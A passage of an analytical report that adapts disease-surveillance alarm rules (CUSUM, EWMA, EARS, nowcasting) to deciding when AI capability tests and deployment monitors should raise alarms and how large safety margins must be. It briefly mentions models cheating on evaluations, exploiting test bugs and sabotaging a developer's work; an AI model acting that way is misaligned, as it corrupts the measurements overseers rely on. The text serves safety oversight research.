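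Human performance is also an unsteady baseline. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) observed that many software developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measurement based on the time each task takes. If a task takes a developer two hours with or without AI, AI would appear to make no difference, even though the developer using it may have finished three other tasks in that time.

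In the trial of AI help with laboratory biology, the designers expected novices without AI to succeed almost three times as often as they actually did. If the designers had compared the AI group with that guess instead of a control group, they would have concluded that AI made novices much worse. A control group tested at the same time protects against this error. But the control condition, "internet without AI", will mean something different in a few years as more of the internet's instructions come from AI, so a later trial of the same design would have a different baseline.

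### Choosing between a fixed and an updated baseline

Britain's Office for National Statistics compared deaths in 2021 with the average for 2015 to 2019. The usual five-year average would have included 2020, when COVID-19 raised the number of deaths, and so would have made the excess in 2021 look smaller. But the office could not keep the old baseline indefinitely, because the population was growing and ageing, and deaths would eventually have exceeded that average even without a pandemic.

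Capability thresholds need a fixed baseline if they are used to judge whether the total danger has grown. A threshold should move only for a reason connected with harm, such as better defences or a new way to misuse a model, and not because someone has released another dangerous model. A developer that moves its threshold could apply the old and new versions to the same model and publish both results, so that outsiders can tell whether the model or the threshold has changed.

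An updated baseline is better for finding out what a particular model adds, or whether a result is surprising. If each of the last four models gained about five points on a test and the next gains 20, the developer should look for leaked answers, a change in the testing software or a real jump in ability. Comparing the new score with a 2023 model's would not show that the gain was unusual, because every recent model scores far above the 2023 model.

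A developer can keep both baselines by running the same tests on each new model, a preserved older model, and the best rival model now available to the public. If the new model is far ahead of the old one but level with the rival, withholding it may achieve little, but the case for stronger safeguards across the industry has grown.

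## Rules for raising an alarm

Once a health agency has a baseline, it needs a rule for deciding when counts have moved away from it. Farrington's method judges each week separately, so it can miss a rise too small to stand out in any one week but that continues for months. Other rules combine evidence from several weeks.

### A fixed limit and a cumulative sum

The simplest rule raises an alarm when the latest value passes a fixed limit, often three standard deviations above the expected value. Engineers call this a Shewhart chart. It ignores earlier values, so ten moderately high weeks in a row raise no alarm if each stays below the limit.

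In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. Page's rule is called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It starts at zero, and each new value changes it as follows:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the latest value exceeds the expected one. In ordinary times z averages zero, so subtracting the constant k tends to lower the sum, S. The sum can't fall below zero, because otherwise a quiet year could make it so negative that it would hide the next rise. The agency raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best choice of k is half the size of the shift the user most wants to detect, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

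The table applies both rules to an invented series. The agency expects 50 cases a week with a standard deviation of 10, and from week 5 the true average rises to 60. The CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Week | Cases | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 42 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 61 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 46 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 59 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 67 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 52 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
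| 8 | 64 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 58 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 56 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 66 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 63 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

The fixed limit is 80 cases, and no week comes near it. The CUSUM passes 4 in week 12, the eighth week of the rise. It also estimates when the rise began, as the week after S was last at zero. Here that is week 5, which is correct.

### Moving averages and the EARS rules

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) also uses past values, but gives the older ones less and less weight:

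new average = λ × latest value + (1 − λ) × previous average

If λ is 0.2, the latest week has a weight of 20%, the week before 16% and the week before that 12.8%. If λ is 1, only the latest week counts and the rule becomes a fixed limit, while a small λ makes it behave more like a CUSUM. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* pairs a λ of 0.2 with an alarm limit that would be 59.8 cases by week 12 of the invented series. The average would have reached 59.3 by then, so this rule would not yet have raised an alarm, but its settings also make false alarms rarer than the CUSUM's do.

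Both methods need a reliable expected value and standard deviation. The CDC's EARS rules are for agencies with little past data, and take both figures from seven recent days. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, set out the three main ones:

- C1 compares today's count with the previous seven days and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations above their mean.
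- C2 does the same but skips the two most recent days, so that the start of an outbreak doesn't immediately raise the baseline.
- C3 takes the C2 scores for today and the two days before, subtracts 1 from each, ignores any negative results and adds up the rest. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds 2.

C2 scores of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9 on three successive days would give C3 a total of 2.4, so C3 would raise an alarm even though C2 stayed well below its own limit of 3.

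C1 and C2 are fixed limits on a moving baseline, although the C stands for CUSUM. A slow rise soon becomes part of that baseline. If the agency applied C2 to the invented weekly series, the baseline for week 12 would be weeks 3 to 9, five of which were already high. Those seven weeks average 58.1 cases, so the 63 cases in week 12 would score only 0.7.

### Average run length

Statisticians compare these rules by their average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm. A good rule has a long average run length when nothing in the series has changed, since any alarm would be false, and a short one when the series has shifted, so that the alarm comes with little delay.

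Bourazas gives an approximation for the CUSUM, due to David Siegmund:

average run length ≈ (e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / 2k²

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the formula gives about 338 observations between false alarms. For a series that has shifted, the user replaces k with k minus the size of the shift. After a shift of one standard deviation, k becomes −0.5 and the formula gives 8.3 observations until an alarm, close to the eight weeks in the invented series.

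| h | Average observations to a false alarm | Average observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |

Raising the alarm threshold h by 1 delays detection by only two observations but cuts the rate of false alarms by almost two-thirds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm would do and how much a late one would do.

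Combining evidence helps most when the shift is small. The next table gives average run lengths from the textbook chapter for versions of the three rules that raise an alarm for falls as well as rises. The CUSUM uses h = 5.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Fixed limit | CUSUM | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
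| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The fixed limit takes four times as long as the CUSUM to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and it gives more false alarms. It is faster only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more.

The average wait between false alarms can also be falsely reassuring. If a fixed limit gives a false alarm every 370 observations on average, half of the waits will be shorter than 257 observations and one in ten will be shorter than 40.

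More seriously, the figures hold only if each observation is independent of the one before. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM that should average 200 observations between false alarms averages only 38 if half of each deviation carries over into the next observation. The usual remedy is to model the carry-over first and then run the CUSUM on the model's prediction errors.

### Three comparisons on disease data

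*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2008) compared the EARS rules with a CUSUM on real reports of Ross River virus, a mosquito-borne infection that causes joint pain and fatigue. The reports covered 5,002 days in Western Australia, from 1991 to 2004, and two epidemiologists studied the graphs and agreed on 15 outbreaks. The CUSUM assumed a negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more than the Poisson does. The researchers adjusted every rule to raise false alarms on about 0.5% of outbreak-free days, and then on about 0.1%.

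| Rule | Outbreaks detected, 0.5% false alarms | Detected in the first week, 0.5% | Outbreaks detected, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EARS C1 | 8 of 15 | 2 | 4 |
| EARS C2 | 8 of 15 | 5 | 6 |
| EARS C3 | 9 of 15 | 6 | 7 |
| CUSUM, 7-day baseline | 13 of 15 | 6 | 12 |
| CUSUM, 28-day baseline | 15 of 15 | 9 | 14 |

The CUSUM detected more outbreaks, especially at the stricter setting, but the EARS rules were quicker when they did detect one. All six of C3's first-week detections came on the first day, whereas the CUSUM with a 28-day baseline detected four outbreaks on the first day and five more later in the week. When Watkins and colleagues combined sensitivity and speed in one score, they found no significant difference between any EARS rule and either of these CUSUMs.

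With only 15 outbreaks, the study could have missed a real difference. The epidemiologists had also chosen each outbreak's start date in hindsight, so an alarm a few days before that date counted as false even if it was a correct early warning.

Simulation avoids both problems, because researchers can create as many outbreaks as they like and know exactly when each one begins. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, ran 21 methods on 231,000 simulated weekly series with different trends, seasons and amounts of random variation. The table shows six of the methods. Its last column is the share of alarm weeks that fell within an outbreak.

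| Method | Outbreak-free weeks with an alarm | Outbreaks detected | Alarm weeks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal regression, negative binomial | 0.7% | 44.8% | 68.4% |
| Farrington, revised version | 1.0% | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| EARS C3 | 7.4% | 54.2% | 24.7% |
| Bayes 3, a prediction from past counts | 11.1% | 83.4% | 23.6% |
| CUSUM with a fitted baseline | 44.2% | 84.4% | 9.9% |

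The methods with few false alarms missed more than half of the outbreaks, and those that caught most outbreaks raised too many false alarms for an agency to investigate. Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that no single method was good enough for a large surveillance system and recommended looking into combinations of methods.

The two studies used the CUSUM differently, which may explain why its poor result seems to contradict the Australian study. Watkins and colleagues adjusted its threshold until false alarms were rare, whereas Bédubourg and Le Strat mostly kept the settings recommended for each method or supplied with the software. For the CUSUM these were k = 1.04 and h = 2.26. By Siegmund's formula, those settings should give one false alarm in roughly 570 weeks, yet the CUSUM was above its limit in 44% of outbreak-free weeks. The formula assumes independent, normally distributed data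 around a known average, and the simulated series were far from meeting those assumptions. An agency or developer that takes h from a textbook table should therefore check the false alarm rate on its own data.

Noufaily and colleagues simulated 16 kinds of daily data, modelled on records England's health agency monitors, such as calls about diarrhoea and visits for insect bites. They ran each kind 100 times with outbreaks of four sizes. Farrington's method had the highest specificity, at 98.1%, compared with 95.3% for RAMMIE and 81.2% for C3. But RAMMIE, a rule the agency had developed for daily data, was the most likely to raise at least one alarm during an outbreak, and typically did so two to three days earlier.

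The difference comes partly from how the researchers applied the methods. Farrington's method is for weekly data, so they ran it on seven-day totals, which dilute a sudden rise. But a high total stays high for several days, so the method raised an alarm on more of the outbreak's days than RAMMIE did. RAMMIE's specificity was particularly low on the series that resembled flu, possibly because it detected seasonal epidemics that the researchers had added but did not count as outbreaks.

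Noufaily and colleagues found no rule that was best on every measure. The ranking of the methods hardly changed with the type of data or the size of the outbreak, so they advised agencies to choose a method based on what they need most. For example, an agency might want the earliest warning if it relies on other systems to confirm outbreaks, or the fewest false alarms if it has few investigators.

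### Eight observations in AI testing

An agency with daily counts collects eight observations in just over a week, but a developer that tests its models once a quarter needs two years. The AI Security Institute found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, performance would double three times before the alarm.

Part of this delay is unnecessary. With quarterly tests, 338 observations between false alarms is about 85 years, which is far more caution than a developer needs. A developer willing to accept one false alarm every five years for each test could lower h to about 1.45. By Siegmund's formula, it would then detect a shift of one standard deviation in about 3.4 quarters, which is still about ten months.

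The developer could also make each observation more precise by using more tasks. If most of the noise comes from having too few tasks, using four times as many would halve the standard deviation, and the same change in ability would be a shift of two standard deviations instead of one. With k raised to 1 and h lowered to about 2.1 to keep false alarms roughly as rare as before, the CUSUM would detect the change in about three observations instead of eight.

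Testing more often would do the most to shorten the wait for an alarm. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. Testing a checkpoint every week would cut that wait from two years to two months, and the alarm could go off before the model was finished. A developer would probably have to use short automated tests, since repeating an expert review or a trial with human participants every week would be impractical.

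Checkpoints are far from independent, though. Each one is nearly the same as the one before, and if the tasks stay the same, a model that happens to do well on them will do so every week. As in Bourazas's example, false alarms could then be several times more frequent than the rates in the tables. It would help to use new tasks of equal difficulty, or to model how each result depends on earlier ones. Such modelling should be easier within one training run, where a developer may have hundreds of checkpoints, than across a handful of finished models.

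A developer must also decide what the CUSUM should measure. If z is the distance from a rising trend, an alarm means only that progress has sped up. To detect a dangerous level of ability, the developer could instead compare two fixed levels, one it considers acceptable and one it considers dangerous.

Bourazas gives a version of the CUSUM for tests that count successes. Suppose each round has 20 fresh tasks, a success rate of 30% is acceptable and 50% marks the danger level. The formula gives a k of 7.9, so each round adds the number of successes minus 7.9 to the running total. A model that solves six tasks lowers the total by 1.9, and one that solves ten raises it by 2.1. If the developer sets h at 6, rounds with 10, 9 and 12 successes would take the total to 2.1, 3.2 and 7.3, and the third round would raise the alarm.

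By a rough calculation, this rule would take about four rounds to detect a model at the danger level, and a model at the acceptable level would go several hundred rounds between false alarms. A fixed limit of 13 successes in one round would raise false alarms about as rarely, roughly once in 780 rounds, but would take between seven and eight rounds on average to detect the dangerous model.

A developer that has investigated an alarm and judged the model safe could restart its CUSUM at half of h instead of at zero, since that judgement might be wrong. Engineers sometimes do this when they restart a machine after a repair, in case the repair failed. In the textbook chapter's example, starting at half of h cuts the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

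### What the CENTRY theorems guarantee

Monitoring a deployed AI system produces many more observations than testing does, because every interaction with a user can count as one. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a statistical model for this kind of monitoring. CENTRY repeatedly predicts the system's next interaction, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the differences to estimate the hidden level of risk that each of the system's components (data, hardware and model) poses. When an estimate passes a preset limit, CENTRY restricts how the system uses that component.

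Banerjee and Raju prove upper limits on both false alarms and delay. In any one cycle in which the risk is at its usual level:

false alarm probability ≤ ½ × e^(−d² / 2v)

Here d is the distance from the usual level to the threshold and v is the variance of the estimate in normal times. If the risk jumps to a new level and stays there, then:

average delay ≤ Δ / ((1 − a) × γ − σ√(2/π))

The delay is measured in cycles. Δ is the distance between the new level and the estimate at the time of the jump, and γ is how far the new level is above the threshold. σ is the standard deviation of the new noise in each cycle, and a is the share of each deviation that carries over to the next cycle.

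The table applies the two formulas to invented values. The usual level is 0, and a and σ are both 0.5, which makes v one third.

| Threshold | New level of risk | Highest false alarm probability per cycle | Longest average delay, in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.12% | 7 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0.004% | 11 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.12% | 30 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.12% | No guarantee |

The first two rows show the same trade-off as raising h in a CUSUM. The last two show that the guarantee weakens quickly as the new level gets closer to the threshold. In the last row, the noise term is larger than the term for the margin, so the formula gives no limit. The same would be true for a capability that rises just past the danger level, although CENTRY might still detect it eventually.

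The theorem limits only the average delay. To get a deadline that CENTRY would meet with 95% probability, Banerjee and Raju divide the limit by 0.05, which raises the 7 cycles in the first row to about 133. That many cycles may take minutes for a busy chatbot, but would take 33 years with quarterly tests.

Both proofs rest on strong assumptions. They treat the estimate as a simple process, already in a steady state, with normally distributed noise. The delay theorem also assumes that the risk jumps once to a constant new level, and that the monitor immediately knows the change in the model behind that jump. A monitor with that knowledge would hardly need to detect the change. A CUSUM, by contrast, needs only a target size for the shift, and its user can calculate how it would perform if the real shift were larger or smaller.

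Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the conditions are restrictive for arbitrary real-world changes and that each deployment would need its own measured baseline, so their theorems are more useful for showing what a delay depends on than for predicting its actual length. The theorems also concern systems already in use, so they can't replace an alarm that has to sound before release.

### When one result is enough

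With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a CUSUM that stands at zero raises an immediate alarm only if a result is more than 4.5 standard deviations above expectation. A result 3.5 standard deviations above would not raise an alarm by itself, although chance alone would produce one at least that high only about once in 4,300 observations. Bourazas and the textbook chapter note that engineers often run a fixed limit alongside a CUSUM for this reason.

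The second rule adds some false alarms. A fixed limit at three standard deviations would shorten the average interval between false alarms from 338 observations to about 230. A limit at four would shorten it only to about 334.

Capability tests offer a better reason to let one result override the sequential rule. A model that completes a dangerous task from start to finish has shown that it can do it, whereas a high average score may be luck. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 newer cybersecurity challenges. If its successor solved one, the average would rise only to 8%, and a CUSUM of scores might barely move. But if that challenge closely resembled a serious attack, the developer should raise the alarm without waiting for several more successes.

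The developer would first have to rule out other explanations for the model's success. The solution may have been in the training data, the model may have exploited a bug in the test, or a tester may have given it a decisive hint. Spending an hour reading the record of the attempt could do more to check these explanations than collecting another quarter's scores. The task must also be close to the real threat, because one correct answer to a textbook question is weak evidence even if the question is hard.

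Later failures should not cancel a confirmed success. A CUSUM falls after low results, which suits outbreaks because they can end. But a model that has broken into a realistic network once and then failed ten times still has some ability to do it. The developer should record the success separately and keep the alarm on until there is reason to think the success was not genuine.

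## Reporting lags and how early to set the threshold

An alarm rule can use only the results that have arrived, and the newest counts are always too low. Someone who falls ill may wait a week before seeing a doctor, and the laboratory then needs time to test the sample and report the result. The CDC says the whole process typically takes two to three weeks for *Salmonella*, so the latest weeks seem to show a decline even when the outbreak is steady. Delays range from several days for influenza to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*, a guide to software for correcting such counts.

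Late reports also delay alarms. A count can stay below the alarm threshold until most cases have been reported, as *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance* points out, so the agency detects the outbreak late or not at all. *Improving Detection Timeliness By Modeling And Correcting For Data Availability Delays* (2022) tested an alarm set to 95% specificity on partly simulated outbreaks. Using the raw counts, the alarm had good sensitivity but was slow.

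### The reporting triangle

Epidemiologists use a nowcast to estimate cases that have not yet been reported. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) explains that they arrange reports in a table, with a row for each event day and a column for each length of reporting delay. Rows for recent days are incomplete because some reports have not arrived, so the data form a triangle, and the nowcast fills in the rest of the table.

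The table shows an invented example. Today is Thursday, and all reports arrive within three days. The agency usually has 30% of a day's cases by that evening, 60% a day later and 90% a day after that.

| Day of illness | Reported the same day | One day later | Two days later | Three days later | Total so far | Usual share in by now | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
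| Tuesday | 5 | 7 | 5 | – | 17 | 90% | 19 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 7 | – | – | 12 | 60% | 20 |
| Thursday | 6 | – | – | – | 6 | 30% | 20 |

For Wednesday, the agency has 12 reports and usually has 60% of a day's cases by now, so it estimates 12 / 0.6 = 20 cases. The raw totals fall from 20 to 6, as if the outbreak were ending, but the nowcast is almost flat.

The estimates are less certain for more recent days. One extra report would raise Tuesday's nowcast by about one case and Thursday's by more than three. If 20 people fell ill each day, the nowcast would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 cases for Tuesday, 3.7 for Wednesday and 6.8 for Thursday. Even these figures assume the agency knows the usual delays exactly.

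### When the delay changes

A nowcast becomes inaccurate if reporting speeds up or slows down. Suppose laboratories start delivering 80% of reports by the next day instead of 60%. With 20 real cases, the agency would receive 16 reports, still divide by 60%, and estimate 27 cases. If the laboratories delivered only 40%, it would receive eight reports and estimate 13 cases.

*A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* describes how delays can change when a disease is spreading quickly. They may shorten because doctors and patients are more alert, or lengthen because the health system is overloaded. Overload is more dangerous, because the nowcast is then too low just when the outbreak is at its worst.

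Because reporting delays changed over time, the mpox researchers fitted their model only to recent days. They needed a period long enough to include nearly all delays and reveal the trend, but a longer period would have included more out-of-date delays.

*Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak* checked how well nowcasts had worked when a dangerous strain of *E. coli* spread in Germany in 2011. The researchers scored each method's estimates against the true number of people in hospital, which was known by the time of the study. They found that measures taken against the outbreak had changed the reporting delays, and extended their model to allow for this. They concluded that nowcasts were valuable in emerging outbreaks.

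### Alarms based on incomplete counts

Waiting for every report is not a practical alternative. *Modelling reporting delays for outbreak detection in infectious disease data* (Noufaily, Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie and colleagues, 2015) studied laboratory reports of 12 infections in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A few reports of each infection took extremely long to arrive. Once a report was very late, its chance of arriving on any given day was roughly constant, so a report three months late was about as likely to arrive the next day as one two months late. Some laboratories also seemed to give up on reporting after a certain delay.

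In *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks from laboratory data with reporting delays*, Noufaily, Farrington and Garthwaite (2016) proposed an alarm that accounts for the delays directly. It monitors how many specimens laboratories have identified in the current and recent weeks, and estimates from about five years of data how many to expect without an outbreak. It also allows for uncertainty about the delays. In simulations and on some real data, it could do better than the rough adjustments agencies were using.

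The agency should compare its incomplete count with the count it would normally have at the same point. If ten people normally fall ill on a Wednesday, the agency would normally have about six reports by Thursday. Twelve reports by Thursday are therefore twice the usual number, even though they are only slightly more than the usual final total of ten.

### The 7-1-7 target

A nowcast makes up for some of the delay, but a health agency can also try to shorten it. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* recounts that in July 2021, public health experts proposed that all countries aim to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response within seven days of notification. The early response consists of seven actions, including starting an investigation, confirming the cause in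 a laboratory and beginning countermeasures in the community.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* applied it to 1,435 events in Thailand.

| Target | Five countries, 2018 to 2022 | Thailand, January 2024 to mid-2025 |
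|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notification within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. Officials in the five countries chose which events to include, and the Thai percentages leave out events with missing dates. Only 827 of the Thai events had enough data to judge all three targets. If all the others had missed at least one target, the share meeting all three would be 29%.

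Speed depended heavily on the disease. In the five countries, 6 of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever met all three targets, but none of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles did. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Bochner and colleagues could identify such obstacles because they had a date for each stage.

It usually takes hindsight to tell when an outbreak began. For a disease new to the area, Bochner and colleagues dated the start to the day the first linked patient developed symptoms, a date known only later. Similarly, after a model passes a dangerous capability test, AI developers could run the test on its earlier checkpoints to find out when the ability appeared.

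### From training to safeguards

AI developers do not appear to publish a comparable record of their delays, but their documents and those of outside testers give an idea of the stages.

A capability first appears during training, when people may not be looking for it. Staff may then start using the model before anyone outside the company knows that it exists. When METR next tests the model, it first chooses the software that will let the model use tools and tries it out on a small set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but runs often fail, and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

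Results can be published weeks after a model's release. METR published its time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI released the model, but published the one for Gemini 3 Pro 11 weeks after release. Outside review adds more time. Anthropic, for example, asks reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. Measures based on past progress, such as the one Anthropic uses for AI-accelerated research, add a further delay because the progress has to happen before it can be measured.

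The table gives an invented timetable that adds up to eight months. The last column assumes that capability doubles every four months.

| Stage | Time | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next round of tests | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| Running the tests | 2 weeks | 1.1 times |
| Analysis and outside review | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Building and checking safeguards | 3 months | 1.7 times |
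| Total | 8 months | 4 times |

The deadline for safeguards depends on the danger. Safeguards against misuse by customers have to be ready when the model goes on sale. Those against theft, or against a model sabotaging the company's own work, have to be ready when the model exists or staff begin to use it, which may be months earlier.

### How often developers test

Early policies set the testing interval partly by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A new method that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles the effective compute of a training run.

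| Policy | Change that calls for an assessment | Time that calls for one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times the effective compute | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No fixed period |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times the effective compute (an aim) | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times the effective compute | 6 months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements |
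| Anthropic, July 2026 | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | 3 to 6 months between risk reports |

Anthropic's 2023 policy also included a numerical safety buffer. The company aimed to set its alarms to go off when a model reached about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

The warning time from the sixfold buffer depended on the pace of progress. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes 9.8 months and a fourfold increase takes 7.6. If the company tested only after each fourfold increase, a model that fell just short of the alarm threshold at one test could be only 2.2 months from the danger level at the next. Testing every three months would leave 6.8 months for analysis and safeguards. If progress were twice as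 fast, the sixfold buffer would last only 4.9 months, and testing every three months would leave 1.9 months.

In the 2024 version, Anthropic asked staff to forecast informally how much a model's results would improve before the next round of tests. In the July 2026 version, it says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so there is no fixed score from which to measure a margin. But it suggests that it may make sense to supplement the AI research threshold with earlier or easier-to-measure ones that require less demanding safeguards.

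Under the 2026 timetable, a new internal model could still go unreported for about seven months, because a risk report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication and the next may come six months later. But if Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. The determination may come well after the model gained the relevant ability.

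### Improvements after the test

A model can also become more useful to an attacker after the test, without further pretraining. Users find better prompts, connect it to better tools, or have it try many solutions and keep the best. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed such techniques in the 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated that achieving the same benchmark gain through training alone would have taken more than five times as much compute for most of the techniques, and more than 20 times as much for some.

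A fivefold gain would have used up nearly all of Anthropic's sixfold buffer. It would have used up less if testers had already used the technique, and gains from overlapping techniques do not simply multiply. But the developer can't know in advance which techniques users will invent.

The developer could estimate later gains with a reporting triangle. Each row would be a model and each column the number of months since its first test, and the developer would regularly retest old models with the latest tools. If models' time horizons in their first tests were typically 60% of those measured a year later, a new model with a time horizon of 12 hours would be estimated to reach 20 hours in a year. This is the same calculation as for the 12 case reports, but much less reliable, because the developer would have data on only a few models. Disease reports also eventually stop arriving, whereas someone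 may find a better way to use an old model years later.

### How far below the danger level

The alarm threshold should be low enough that a model series just reaching it will not pass the danger level before the safeguards are ready. If capability doubles at a steady rate, then:

alarm threshold = danger level / 2^(lag / doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months and the lag is eight months, capability will double twice during the lag, so the threshold should be a quarter of the danger level. If the danger level were a time horizon of 40 hours, the alarm should sound at 10 hours.

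The right doubling time is less clear. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that METR's time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but that the doubling time fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, measured growth since 2024 was roughly tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 110 days.

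| Doubling time | Margin for an eight-month lag | Alarm threshold for a danger level of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 2.2 times | 18 hours |
| 185 days | 2.5 times | 16 hours |
| 135 days | 3.5 times | 11 hours |
| 110 days | 4.6 times | 9 hours |

Progress may since have sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's confidential data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The public models alone do not clearly show this acceleration, because some of the evidence comes from models Anthropic had not released. A developer that estimated growth only from public models could therefore set its margin too small.

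Halving the doubling time squares the margin a developer needs. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a developer with an eight-month lag would need a factor of 16 instead of four. The ends of METR's interval would give factors of about 6 and 64. With a factor of 16, the alarm for a 40-hour danger level would sound at 2.5 hours, only slightly above the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 in 2025. It would be of little use now, because every leading model would set it off. Cutting the lag to four months would help more, because a factor of four would then be enough again.

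The developer could also rely on a pause, withholding the model until the safeguards are ready, as Karnofsky's if-then commitment requires. If it were certain to do this, it would not need a margin against misuse by customers, but it would still need one against theft and dangers from internal use. A margin also makes a pause less likely to be necessary, which matters if competitors or investors would press the developer to break its promise.

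### Where the formula can fail

The formula assumes smooth growth, but capability can jump from one model to the next. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. At the pace suggested by the jump from Opus 4.5, a fourfold margin would last about four months instead of eight, though the size of that jump is uncertain.

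The time horizons themselves may also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A developer that defines its danger level by real human working time might therefore need about a ninefold margin instead of a fourfold one. The error would matter much less if the developer set both the danger level and the alarm threshold from results on the same tasks.

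Finally, health agencies can make nowcasts because they have thousands of past cases with known dates, from which they can learn the usual delay. AI developers have far fewer cases, and each new generation of models may bring different tests, tools and reviewers. Until developers have recorded enough dates to know how long each stage takes, they would do better to base the margin on the longest plausible lag than on the average.

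## The costs of missed and false alarms

A wide safety margin makes a late alarm less likely, but it also causes some models to set off the alarm long before they are dangerous. The number of false alarms a developer or health agency should accept to avoid a miss depends on the harm each mistake does.

### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that the event is real. F is the cost of a false alarm, meaning what the response costs when there was nothing to respond to. M is the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that a prompt response would have prevented, minus the cost of that response. Raising the alarm risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Staying silent risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × M. Raising the alarm is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

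p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the agency should act once the probability that the threat is real passes 10%. If the two do equal harm, it should wait until the probability reaches 50%.

A developer can use this to set an alarm threshold on a test. Suppose it thinks a model has a 5% chance of being past the danger level, and that a miss would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm. It should then raise the alarm once the probability reaches 10%, which takes a result at least 2.1 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. Nine out of ten alarms that only just meet this standard will be false, so a low positive predictive value does not by itself show that the threshold is wrong.

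### A month early or a month late

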